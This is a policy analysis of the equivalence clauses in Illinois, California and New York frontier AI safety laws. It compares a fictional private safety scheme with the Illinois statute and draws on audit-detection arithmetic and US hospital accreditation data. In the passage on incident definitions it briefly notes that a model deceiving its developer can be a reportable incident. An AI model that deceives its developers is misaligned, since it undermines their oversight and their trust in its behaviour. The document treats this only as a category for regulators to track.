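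The Court allowed self-certification, but held that such a system is reliable only if it has effective ways to detect and punish violations. The more basic problem with Safe Harbour was that its principles bound the companies but not the US government, and US national security requirements overrode them. The Commission had approved the arrangement without finding that US law limited the government's access to the data or gave Europeans an effective remedy.

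A replacement called Privacy Shield lasted from 2016 to July 2020. It included an ombudsperson to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. In Schrems's second case, the Court found that the ombudsperson was not sufficiently independent and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

This is the hardest of the three tests to pass with paperwork alone. It also gives companies the least certainty. They relied on Safe Harbour for fifteen years and on Privacy Shield for four before the Court struck each one down.

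An outcome test is also hard to apply to catastrophic AI risk because catastrophes are too rare to measure directly. Suppose the statute would keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.5%, and an inferior scheme would let it rise to 1%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is about 97.5% under the statute and 95% under the scheme. A regulator that saw no catastrophe in five years would learn almost nothing about which was better, even though the yearly risk is twice as high under the scheme. The regulator would have to judge equivalence from more frequent events, such as late reports or test failures that a developer ignored.

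### Illinois's conditions for equivalence

Three American states have written equivalence clauses into their frontier AI laws, and WSGR Data Advisor describes the Illinois clause as the broadest. It is section 17 of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It requires the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security to consult the state's attorney general and designate one or more federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that developers can follow instead of the act.

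The test is line by line in that a federal document has to meet every condition in the section, so very strict audits can't compensate for weak incident reporting. Within each subject, however, the agency mostly has to decide whether the federal requirements are "substantially equivalent", which leaves room for a strict requirement to offset a weak one. The act doesn't define the phrase.

The incident-reporting condition looks the simplest. It requires the federal standards to be substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report from when they know enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The agency would have to compare when each reporting period starts as well as how long it lasts. If a federal rule allowed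 72 hours from the end of an internal investigation, the period would be the same length, but reports could arrive weeks later.

The agency would also have to compare definitions. In Illinois, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) is reportable in itself only if it results in death or injury. If a model deceives its developer, that can be reportable even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A federal rule that covered every theft but no deception would be stricter than Illinois's on theft and weaker on deception. The act contains no method for weighing these differences.

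The federal document must be "intended to assess, detect, or mitigate" catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the act. This is the loosest condition, since it concerns what the document is intended to do. It is also hard to apply, because the act leaves much to each developer's own framework. A federal rule that banned the release of models above a fixed level of danger would probably protect people better, but in a different way. This condition also omits the words "or stricter", which appear in the conditions on reporting and audits. It would be odd for the agency to reject a document for being too protective, but an opponent could cite the omission to argue that it should.

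California and New York have no counterpart to the condition on independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the federal standard must require outside audits at least as rigorous as Illinois's. A faithful comparison would include the auditor's independence. In Illinois, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result.

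The federal document apparently has to go further than Illinois does on audits. It must require audits of both the developer's risk assessments and its incident reporting. Illinois's audits cover the section of the act on frameworks and transparency, while the duty to report incidents to the state is in a different section. Illinois also won't require audits until January 2028, but section 17 makes no exception for 2027, so a federal document without audits may not qualify even before Illinois's requirement begins.

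Before the bill passed, TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. That may be true, but it doesn't address the lack of standards. If auditors don't agree on how to audit frontier AI safety, the agency will find it hard to say whether a federal audit is equivalent to an Illinois one.

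### What a developer gains by declaring

A designated document has no effect on a developer until the developer declares to the agency that it intends to use the document. The developer is then deemed to comply with the Illinois act "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard becomes a violation of the act. A developer can therefore turn federal guidance that wouldn't otherwise bind it into a duty under state law. Because of the declaration, the state also knows which rules to hold the developer to, and the developer can't choose between them after something goes wrong.

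Deemed compliance covers duties that the conditions for it do not address. The Illinois General Assembly provided for deemed compliance with "this Act", which also protects employees who report dangers and requires developers to disclose their owners and publish a report on each new model. No condition in section 17 requires the federal document to cover any of these matters. Read broadly, the clause would let a developer satisfy all its Illinois duties through a federal document that covers only some of them.

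Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reads the clause more narrowly, saying that a developer is deemed to comply with the "corresponding requirements" of the act. This is the more sensible result, and the phrase "to the extent that" gives it some support, but section 17 doesn't use the word "corresponding". The agency could settle much of the uncertainty by listing the duties that each designated document replaces.

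### Why a private scheme can't qualify by itself

Illinois can designate only federal laws, regulations and guidance documents. Its agency would have no power to recognise rules written by the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, even if they were better than any government's. The same limit applies in California and New York.

A private scheme could qualify indirectly if a federal document adopted its rules. Illinois would then designate that document, and developers would follow the private rules it contained. Federal agencies often adopt technical standards this way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, makes parts of a code by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers binding on nuclear power plants.

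The drawback is that updates would take longer. When a federal regulation incorporates a private standard, it adopts a particular edition, and the agency has to amend the regulation to adopt a newer one. If each of the quarterly revisions Hassabis proposes needed federal approval before it counted in Illinois, an industry scheme would lose much of its advantage over legislation.

A guidance document would be quicker to update, because an agency can usually issue one without the full procedure for making regulations. But guidance generally can't compel anybody, and Illinois's audit condition calls for a document that "requires" developers to undergo audits. The agency might accept guidance that made audits part of the standard, since developers would bind themselves to it by declaring, but a court could reasonably disagree.

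The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 is a poor candidate. Even if Illinois accepted it as federal guidance, the agency would still need to find a standard for reporting incidents.

### The narrower clauses in California and New York

California wrote its clause first, in *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025). New York's version is in the amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) published in January. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, partly to align the state's law with California's. Both clauses let a federal document replace only the duty to report critical safety incidents.

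| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates the document | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Power or duty | May designate, by regulation | May designate, by regulation | Must designate, on its website |
| Requirements the document must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, treatment of catastrophic risk, audits |
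| Duties that the document replaces | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Those in the act, to the extent that the developer meets the federal standard |
| State gets copies of federal incident reports | No such requirement | Yes, at the same time | No such requirement |
| If the document stops qualifying | Office must revoke the regulation | Office must revoke the regulation | Agency must update its guidance |

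In California and New York, the federal document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to do so in a way equivalent to state law. The summary by Morrison Foerster (2025) joined this condition to the reporting condition with "or", but the California statute requires a document to meet both.

The narrower clauses are safer because they excuse a developer only from the duty that the equivalence test covers. A developer that follows a federal reporting rule instead of California's still has to publish its framework and send the state summaries of its internal risk assessments. If the state mistakenly designates a weak document as equivalent, it loses only one protection.

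But the two states set different benchmarks. A federal rule with a 15-day deadline could qualify in California but almost certainly not in New York, where the limit is 72 hours. A federal rule as strict as New York's would satisfy both states, so in practice the strictest state would set the standard for developers who wanted to follow one rule everywhere.

New York is also the only one of the three states that requires developers to send it copies of their federal incident reports. This takes almost no extra work, since the developer has already written the report. Without the copies, a state could accept an excellent federal reporting system and never learn of an emergency affecting its own residents. California and Illinois would benefit from adopting the same requirement.

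### No designations yet

No state appears to have designated a federal document by early December 2026. In August, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where developers file their California reports, explained how to report incidents to the state and listed no federal alternative. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force.

Without a federal law on incident reports or audits, the Illinois agency has little to designate. It must designate at least one document, but section 17 sets no deadline, and the agency can't lawfully designate a document that fails the conditions. It may therefore have to publish a procedure for declarations that developers have no way to make.

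The most likely future candidate is the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), a new Commerce Department official would receive incident reports, set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, and license independent verification organizations. The bill therefore covers all three of Illinois's subjects, although the agency would still have to compare the details.

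The bill could also reverse the comparison. Its original text would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan's office proposed a federal minimum instead, which would preserve more protective state laws and override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raised the question of who would decide whether a state law was "more protective".

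The choice of test would matter as much as who applied it. Suppose Illinois had stricter audit rules than the federal law but weaker incident reporting rules. Under a line-by-line test, Illinois would keep its audit rules and lose its reporting rules. Under a whole-scheme test, someone would have to decide which law was better overall, and Illinois would keep or lose both sets of rules together.

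### A test for private schemes

If a legislature did let private schemes qualify directly, no single test would suit every duty. Duties that give information to the state or the public, or that protect employees who speak up, should be tested line by line. Other protections usually depend on them, so stronger requirements elsewhere can't replace them. They also take little work to meet. An Illinois incident report needs only the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies, and a short description. If a private scheme can't accommodate such a report, its backers are probably trying to avoid disclosure more than paperwork.

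The regulator can be more flexible about how a developer tests its models and controls their risks, because methods are changing quickly. Here, comparing the scheme as a whole with the legal requirements would let permanent evaluators replace a yearly audit, if they were at least as independent as the auditors and checked the same things. The regulator should record which strength it accepts as making up for which weakness, so that others can challenge the decision and the regulator can reconsider it if the strength disappears.

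The certificate should expire unless the operator can show that the scheme works in practice, a condition drawn from Schrems. The condition applies to keeping the certificate because, at first, the regulator can judge little beyond the rules and the operator's plans for enforcing them. After a year or two, it can find out whether the evaluators got the access they were promised and whether the operator punished anyone who refused to give it.

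## A worked comparison of a private scheme with the Illinois law

Suppose five AI developers have set up a safety scheme, called the Prairie Scheme, and ask Illinois to treat membership as compliance with SB 315. The scheme is fictional, but this comparison uses the real Illinois rules.

Participants must report serious incidents to the scheme operator within five days, undergo two outside audits a year and let outsiders test every new model before release. The operator can expel a participant that breaks the rules but can't fine it. Only the operator and the participant see the audit reports. For simplicity, assume that the scheme defines incidents as Illinois does and that its reporting deadline runs from the same moment.

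| | Prairie Scheme (fictional) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary incident reports | To the operator, within five days | To the state, within 72 hours |
| Incidents that put lives in imminent danger | No separate rule | To a suitable authority, within 24 hours |
| Outside audits | Two a year | One a year, from 2028 |
| Who sees the audit report | Operator and participant | State and public, with redactions |
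| Compulsory outside test before release | Yes | No |
| Punishment | Expulsion | Civil penalties |

Under the Illinois law, a large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and must summarise in its report on each new model how far outside evaluators took part. California and New York also require the description in the framework, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a self-described policy commitment. A developer could apparently satisfy the Illinois wording by stating truthfully that outsiders had little to do with the model.

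### Why Illinois would have to refuse

Section 17 of the Illinois law covers only federal documents, so the state's emergency management agency would have to reject the Prairie Scheme without considering how good its rules are.

A weaker federal document could get further. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in mid-2026, would give developers 15 days to report most incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of an incident also leaves out models that deceive their developers. If a federal agency issued guidance with the same terms, Illinois could at least compare it with state law, but would presumably find the reporting rules too weak.

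Latham & Watkins suggest that a federal framework could qualify if the Trump administration added audits, incident reporting and risk assessments to the voluntary model reviews it introduced in June 2026. But Nolan (2026) reported in August, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, that the government was not publishing its rules for frontier models, so Illinois could hardly designate them on its website.

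Participants could still use their work for the scheme to help comply with the Illinois law. One of their two audits could also serve as the yearly Illinois audit if it met the statute's conditions on access, competence, independence and content. The statute requires the developer to retain the auditor, so the developer should sign the contract even if the operator chooses the firm. A participant could also send the same incident report to the operator and the state. A certificate would therefore save participants little work on audits and incident reports. It would mainly let them report later and keep their audit reports private, and a regulator should ask why they want to do so.

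### Line by line

If the legislature deleted the word "federal" from section 17 and changed nothing else, the Prairie Scheme would still fail on reporting, because its five-day deadline is two-thirds longer than the law's 72 hours. The extra two days would matter a great deal if someone were using a stolen model to attack hospitals, which weakens any argument by the applicants that the deadlines are "substantially equivalent". The same five-day rule would easily meet California's ordinary deadline of 15 days.

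Deleting one word would also create a problem. Section 17 doesn't require incident reports to reach Illinois, which makes some sense when a federal agency receives them instead. Under a private scheme, the operator might be the only body outside the company to learn of an incident.

The scheme meets Illinois's requirement for the number of audits. But its other audit rules have to match Illinois's too, and the scheme would probably fail that comparison because it keeps the reports private. The outside tests don't count toward equivalence because Illinois has no equivalent requirement.

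The Prairie Scheme's lack of fines matters less than the table suggests, because Section 17 has no condition about punishment and a participant that broke the designated scheme's rules would still violate the Illinois act. However, the Illinois General Assembly listed the failures that carry a civil penalty, and skipping an outside test before release is not one of them. The attorney general might therefore have no penalty to seek if a participant broke the outside testing rule, which is the scheme's most valuable.

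### The scheme as a whole

Under a whole-scheme test, the regulator could weigh the second audit and the outside tests against the late reports. The applicants would have a reasonable case, because the Illinois audit mostly checks whether a developer did what it said it would, whereas an outside tester may find a dangerous ability before any customer can use it. Preventing one bad release could matter more than learning of many incidents two days sooner.

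The tests take place before release, so they don't cover a model that a developer uses only inside the company. Illinois requires a developer's framework to address that use. The rulebook also requires a test but not a good result, so a participant could receive alarming findings, release the model anyway and remain a member in good standing.

A regulator could still reasonably certify the scheme on this test, but it should refuse if it accepts that strengths elsewhere in the scheme can't replace prompt reports to the state.

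### How many breaches the audits would find

An outcome test requires numbers, and the ones below are assumed for illustration. Suppose a developer has quietly stopped using a safeguard that its framework promises. The yearly Illinois audit has a 50% chance of finding this breach. Each Prairie audit is shorter and has a 35% chance.

If the two Prairie audits err independently, the chance that both miss the breach is 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%. The chance that at least one finds it is:

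1 − 0.65² = 0.58

The scheme would then find 58% of such breaches in a year, compared with 50% under the statute. But if both audits use the same methods and miss the same breaches, the second adds nothing and the scheme finds only 35%. The same rulebook could therefore produce better results than the law or much worse ones, depending on whether the second audit finds breaches that the first missed.

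Most real pairs of audits would fall in between. Suppose the second audit finds a share *q* of the breaches the first one missed. The scheme then finds 0.35 + 0.65*q* of all breaches, which reaches 50% when *q* is about 23%. So the regulator needs to know whether the second audit catches roughly a quarter of what the first one missed, not whether the audits are fully independent.

Overlap between the two audits is a reasonable concern. The same firm might do both with the same checklist, interview the same managers and rely on documents that the developer selected. Even separate firms might hire from the same small group of specialists. Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to qualify in Illinois at first, because financial auditors may lack AI expertise and AI researchers may lack audit experience.

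The calculation also assumes that the breach lasts long enough for both audits to have a chance of finding it. Suppose instead that it lasts three months and leaves no trace afterwards. A yearly audit has a 25% chance of falling within those three months, so the statute's audit finds 12.5% of these breaches. There is a 50% chance that one of two evenly spaced audits does, so the scheme's audits find 17.5%. The scheme finds more even if its two audits are identical, because they are too far apart for a three-month breach to overlap with both. Frequent audits are therefore most useful for catching short breaches, while using different audit methods matters more for breaches that persist.

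Finding a breach helps the public only if the developer fixes it. If fear of penalties and bad publicity leads developers to fix 90% of the breaches that the Illinois audit finds, they will fix 45% of all lasting breaches under the law. With independent audits, developers in the Prairie Scheme would have to fix 78% of its findings to match that. With identical audits, the scheme could not match it, because fixing every finding would correct only 35% of lasting breaches. The threat of expulsion might be enough to reach 78%, but the operator would be threatening companies that pay for the scheme.

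### How real arrangements compare

The Prairie Scheme is more specific than most of what the industry has published. The nearest real counterpart to its five-day rule is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft system for reporting security incidents that involve AI. The Open Secure AI Alliance proposed SAFE in August 2026. The alliance had more than 120 member organisations, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

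| | Draft SAFE exchange | White House accord | Planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | To the exchange, within four business days | No deadline | Guidelines planned, no deadline announced |
| Outside audits | Not covered | One external auditor for each company, no set frequency | Qualifications for auditors planned |
| Compulsory outside test before release | No | No | Support for outside testers planned |
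| Punishment | None | None | No powers announced |

SAFE's four business days amount to four to six calendar days, leaving aside public holidays, so the exchange would also fail the Illinois reporting test. Cybersecurity Dive reported that members would also have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible data exposure and 30 days to publish a preliminary report. The publication requirement is more open than Illinois's law, which exempts incident reports from public records requests. But OpenAI and Anthropic did not belong to the alliance, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a system for shared learning that respects members' existing legal duties. SAFE's sponsors are not asking any state to accept it as a substitute for the law.

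The White House accord has more prominent members and vaguer terms. Its December deadline applies only to hiring external auditors, and Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* adds that the accord has no detailed standards for what they must test. A company could therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. An Illinois official could not do the detection calculation, because the accord does not specify how often audits happen or what they examine.

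Companies' own frameworks are harder to fit into a table because each is different and much of the wording is loose. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria to find out what each one commits its company to do. A regulator would need to find out the same for every company framework that formed part of a scheme.

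Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers outside review of the company's risk reports, including how Anthropic selects reviewers and what access they get. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, request these reviews and approve the reviewers. This is closer to an Illinois audit than anything in the accord. However, the reviewers start from a report that the company wrote about itself, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, found that the risk reports still relied largely on self-reporting.

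The policy also changes quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 in February, and version 3.4 took effect in July. The company publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's law. An applicant would have to specify which of a participant's documents the scheme relies on and what happens when the participant rewrites it.

### Conditions that would repair the scheme

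The reporting gap is the easiest to close. Participants would have 72 hours to send the state the report they already write for the operator, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if lives were in imminent danger. The scheme could keep its five-day deadline for a fuller account.

The regulator could require two different firms to do the audits. Each would design its own tests, and neither would see the other's findings until it had finished. If there aren't enough qualified firms, one audit could concentrate on records and interviews while the other examined the safeguards directly. The regulator should also make the certificate depend on the second audit finding at least 23% of the serious breaches that the first missed, a share it could estimate from its own inspections. The 23% comes from the assumed detection rates, so the regulator would have to recalculate it from real ones. Redacted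 audit reports should go to the state and the public within 30 days, as they do under the statute.

If a participant's model does badly on the outside tests, the participant should at least have to tell the state before releasing it and explain what has been changed. The regulator could also require a test before a participant starts using a powerful new model widely inside the company. Another useful idea, from the Great American AI Act draft, is that verifiers might have to file a supplementary report when unexpected abilities cast doubt on an earlier favourable finding.

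The scheme's operator can't fine anyone, but the Illinois law offers a way around this. From 2028, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a large developer that doesn't comply with its own framework. If participants copied the scheme's rules on audits and tests into the frameworks they publish under the law, the attorney general could seek a penalty for breaking those rules, even without a certificate. But a developer can change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The regulator would therefore have to forbid participants from removing the scheme's rules while they relied on the certificate, and the certificate would have to leave the framework duty in force.

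It should leave several other duties in force, because the Prairie Scheme has no substitute for them. These include the protections for employees who report dangers, the ban on materially false statements and the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use.

With these conditions, the scheme would match the Illinois law on reporting and publication and exceed it on testing. Whether its audits were as good would still depend on how much they overlapped.

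### What the application should contain

The regulator can't discover that overlap from a rulebook, so it needs the scheme's working records too. Illinois's list of what an audit report must contain is a good model. The list includes the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the information they reviewed, and the lead auditor has to sign the report. The federal draft would add the period covered and any limits on the assessment. An operator applying for a certificate should supply:

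- the full rulebook, with each rule set beside the Illinois duty it would replace and every unmatched duty marked
- the contracts that bind participants, auditors and testers, including their rights of access and their freedom to speak to the state
- each participant's current framework, with all changes since it joined
- the plans for both yearly audits, with the names of the firms and staff, who pays them, and which methods and sources the audits share
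- unredacted reports from past audits, with a list of what the second audit found that the first had missed
- the results and dates of outside tests, the release date of each model, and what the developer changed in between
- a log of incidents with the time when the participant first had reason to believe each had happened and the time when it reported it
- every complaint, warning and expulsion, including cases in which a participant left before the operator reached a decision
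- a statement that the file is complete, signed by a named officer of the operator

A new scheme won't have most of these records. It could instead have both audit firms examine the same participant separately, and the regulator could compare their findings. One such trial wouldn't be enough to estimate *q* reliably, but it could show that the two firms were doing essentially the same audit.

The legislature would also have to protect the application file from public disclosure. Illinois exempts incident reports, unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from public records requests, but the audit exemption covers only audits the statute requires. A private scheme's extra audits and test results might not qualify. Some would describe weaknesses the developer hadn't yet fixed, so applicants would have a legitimate reason to withhold them unless the law kept them confidential.

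## Checking whether the scheme works in practice

A regulator could have every record on that list and still be unsure whether the scheme protects anyone. Most of the records show whether participants kept their promises. The regulator also has to find out whether the promises were good enough, which is much harder.

### Compliance and adequacy

A developer might promise in its framework to ask each new model 20 set questions to check whether it will help with biological weapons. An auditor who reads the logs and sees that staff asked all 20 would correctly report that the developer followed its framework. But if the questions are so easy that a dangerous model and a harmless one give much the same answers, following the framework achieves very little. Another developer may have excellent tests but skip them whenever a release is running late.

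The regulator can't look at only one of these failures. If a framework would prevent 60% of serious harms when followed, and the developer follows it 90% of the time, it prevents about 54% (0.6 × 0.9). A framework that would prevent 90%, but that the developer follows only 60% of the time, prevents the same share, yet an auditor who looks only at compliance will give the first developer a far better report.

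The Illinois General Assembly asked auditors to check only compliance. Auditors must explain any material departures from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls, but they are asked to recommend improvements only to how the developer ensures compliance. An auditor who thinks a developer has set its danger thresholds far too high has no duty to report it.

The state also sees less than the auditor does, because the developer sends it a redacted copy of the audit report, and officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a redacted version. The developer chooses what to remove, but only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

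These are good reasons to keep something off a public website but weaker reasons to keep it from the state, especially as the act already exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests. If an auditor found a flaw in a developer's security for its model weights, the developer could probably redact the finding, even though the state would badly need to know about it.

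The Great American AI Act, the federal discussion draft of June 2026, would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The verifier would check that the developer followed its framework and also assess whether the framework achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Verifiers would report to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which could revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods became obsolete.

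This gives verifiers much more discretion. Two competent auditors should agree on whether staff ran a test, but they may well disagree about whether the test would reveal a dangerous ability. The government should decide how much risk is acceptable, because that isn't a technical question, and leave verifiers to judge whether a framework meets the standard.

Illinois doesn't require frameworks to be adequate, so on a line-by-line test a private scheme shouldn't have to prove that its own are. But if an operator wants its stronger testing to make up for a missing rule, it has to show how much harm the testing prevents, and compliance records can't show that.

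Verifiers should report separately on whether participants follow the scheme's rules and whether those rules are good. The scheme should discipline participants that ignore good rules, but it needs to replace bad rules even if every participant follows them.

### Private inspectors in American hospitals

The best evidence on private checks that stand in for public ones comes from American hospitals. A hospital must meet federal health and safety conditions before it can receive payments from Medicare, the public health insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. It can ask a state agency to inspect it or get accredited by a private body. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, treats an accredited hospital as meeting the conditions. Accreditors survey more than 9,000 healthcare providers a year, according to a CMS fact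 sheet (2026).

*Medicare* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, examined how well this worked at 500 hospitals. The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor, surveyed each hospital between 2000 and 2002, and state inspectors checked it against Medicare's conditions within 60 days. Specialists at CMS, such as nurses and building engineers, decided whether the Joint Commission had reported anything comparable to each serious deficiency the state found. They also considered whether the deficiency had probably existed when the Joint Commission visited, and they heard the Commission's objections.

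State inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 of the 500 hospitals. The Joint Commission had missed them at 123 of the 157, or 78%. Of the 241 individual serious deficiencies, it missed 167, or 69%. At one Alabama hospital, nobody had done the required yearly inspections of the fire alarms and extinguishers. At a Texas hospital, nurses were giving care outside accepted standards of practice.

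Serious deficiencies were still fairly rare. The state inspectors had checked about 11,000 conditions across the sample, and hospitals failed about 2% of them. The Joint Commission could therefore accurately say that the hospitals it accredited met 98% of the requirements. But that figure measures the hospitals' compliance rather than the accreditor's care in inspecting them, so a careless accreditor could have reported the same figure.

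The Joint Commission did worst on the physical environment, which includes fire safety. It missed 81% of the serious deficiencies there, compared with 60% of those in patient care. It relied partly on hospitals to assess their own compliance with the fire code, which is a concern for any scheme built around developers' reports about themselves. Part of the gap may instead be due to the two sets of inspectors using different editions of the code.

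The latest comparable figures are in CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). They cover several accreditors and stop in March 2020, when the agency suspended these inspections because of the pandemic. The disparity rate in the table, the agency's preferred measure, is the number of facilities where the accreditor missed something serious divided by the number inspected.

| Facilities and fiscal year | Inspected by both | Serious deficiencies found by the state | Missed by the accreditor | Share missed | Disparity rate |
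|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, 2000–2002 | 500 | 157 | 123 | 78% | 25% |
| Hospitals, 2019 | 99 | 48 | 42 | 88% | 42% |
| Hospitals, 2020 (to March 4) | 40 | 19 | 18 | 95% | 45% |
| Home health agencies, 2019 | 84 | 8 | 7 | 88% | 8% |

In 2019, accreditors missed the same share of deficient facilities among hospitals as among home health agencies, which send nurses to patients' homes. Yet the disparity rate was 42% for hospitals and 8% for home health agencies. State inspectors had found serious problems at about half the hospitals but at fewer than a tenth of the agencies, so the agencies' accreditors had fewer deficient facilities to miss. GAO had pointed out this flaw in the measure in 2004 with an extreme case. An accreditor that missed all 14 deficient hospitals in a sample of 79 would have a disparity rate of 18%, below the 20% at which an accreditor's status normally comes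 under review.

An AI regulator can make validation checks by inspecting some participants itself to test the verifiers' findings. It should then publish the share of known breaches that the verifiers missed, because a low number of inspections with missed breaches may only mean that there were few breaches to find.

The rise from 78% to 95% doesn't show that accreditation got worse. The later samples are small, and CMS counts a hospital as a miss if the accreditor overlooked any one of its serious deficiencies. The Joint Commission had made some of the same findings as the state at all five psychiatric hospitals in the 2020 sample, but its disparity rate was still 100%.

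### The accreditors' reply

Accreditors say the two inspections measure different things. In 2004 the Joint Commission blamed the disagreements partly on the time between visits, on state inspectors who interpreted the conditions differently, and on inspectors' biases. It also complained that GAO had ignored problems the Joint Commission found and the states did not. One of its officials, quoted in *‘Surveyors will be more watchful than ever,’ expert says*, contrasted looking at a facility "from the enforcement angle" with helping it improve, which she described as the Joint Commission's work.

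The delay between the accreditor's survey and the state's inspection can greatly inflate the accreditor's apparent miss rate. Suppose 100 hospitals have a serious deficiency and the accreditor finds 50 of them. Within a few weeks, 36 of those 50 fix the problem. State inspectors then find the 64 hospitals that are still deficient, including 14 that the accreditor had caught. The accreditor really missed half of the deficient hospitals, but it appears to have missed 50 out of 64, or 78%, because the state's count leaves out the 36 that fixed the problem after the accreditor found it.

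Nobody knows how many hospitals made repairs that quickly, so the 78% figure could be badly exaggerated or nearly right. But repairs can't explain the 123 hospitals, about a quarter of the whole sample, where state inspectors found a serious deficiency that the Joint Commission had not reported. Federal specialists thought these deficiencies had probably been there all along.

State inspections were also an imperfect benchmark. California, Illinois and Ohio found serious deficiencies in more than 45% of their inspections, while Florida and New York found them in fewer than 10% and Louisiana found none. Hospitals probably don't differ that much between states, so some inspectors must have missed many deficiencies or applied the conditions much more strictly than others.

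GAO also didn't count the deficiencies that only the accreditor found, so its figures can't show how many the states missed. The accreditor overlooked many serious problems, but state inspectors working alone might have overlooked many too. A regulator assessing equivalence needs to know how many deficiencies each of them missed.

The hospital evidence shows that a good rulebook isn't enough. The Joint Commission described its standards as more comprehensive than Medicare's, and a line-by-line comparison might well have confirmed this, but the inspection failed. The figures don't show whether patients came to more harm as a result, which an outcome test would check.

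### Watching the inspectors

The US government has decided to end repeat inspections. CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), a final rule effective from June 2027, instead has government observers watch an accreditor's inspectors at work. Most commenters on this part of the proposal wanted the agency to reduce or abandon repeat inspections. They argued that the method burdened hospitals with two full inspections in 60 days and compared results from different points in time.

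Under the new method, the agency will calculate a "process disparity rate", the share of the required checks that the accreditor's inspectors left out:

(expected checks − observed checks) ÷ expected checks

If inspectors should examine 100 conditions but examine only 75, the rate of unexamined conditions is 25%. This rate averaged 10% across 11 hospital inspections in a pilot between June 2018 and July 2019. It isn't comparable to the 42% disparity rate for hospitals in 2019, because an inspector can examine every condition on the list and still fail to notice that a hospital doesn't meet one of them.

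CMS used 2018 data to illustrate how it might sort inspection subjects by the quality of the accreditors' process and of their results. In six subjects, including emergency services and medical staff, the process raised no concerns but the results needed improvement. The original proposal would have kept both kinds of check, but the final rule keeps only the observation.

Watching inspections is a better way to learn why inspectors miss things. During the pilot, observers saw that some accreditors kept to strict timetables even when a problem needed more investigation, asked yes-or-no questions where state inspectors would have probed further, or accepted a hospital's word without checking documents. An AI verifier could easily develop the same habits, and a regulator who read only the finished audit report might never find out.

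GAO had earlier found that nursing home inspectors might work more attentively when observed. The agency was reassured that accreditors in its pilot didn't seem to send their strongest teams, but an average team can still be unusually careful for a day. An AI regulator should therefore observe some audits to improve the verifiers' methods and repeat others to find out whether those methods work.

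### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a scheme with five participants runs for four years without a catastrophe. That is 20 developer-years of experience, and its supporters will certainly mention it. The highest yearly risk consistent with such a record, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the value of *p* that gives a 5% chance of 20 quiet developer-years in a row:

(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

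Even if each developer had a yearly risk of about 14%, there would still have been a one-in-twenty chance of seeing nothing. No regulator would knowingly accept a risk near that high. Lowering the upper limit on yearly risk to 1% would take about 300 developer-years, or 60 years for a scheme of this size. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year and is independent across developers. But models are becoming more capable, and participants in one scheme may share the same blind spots.

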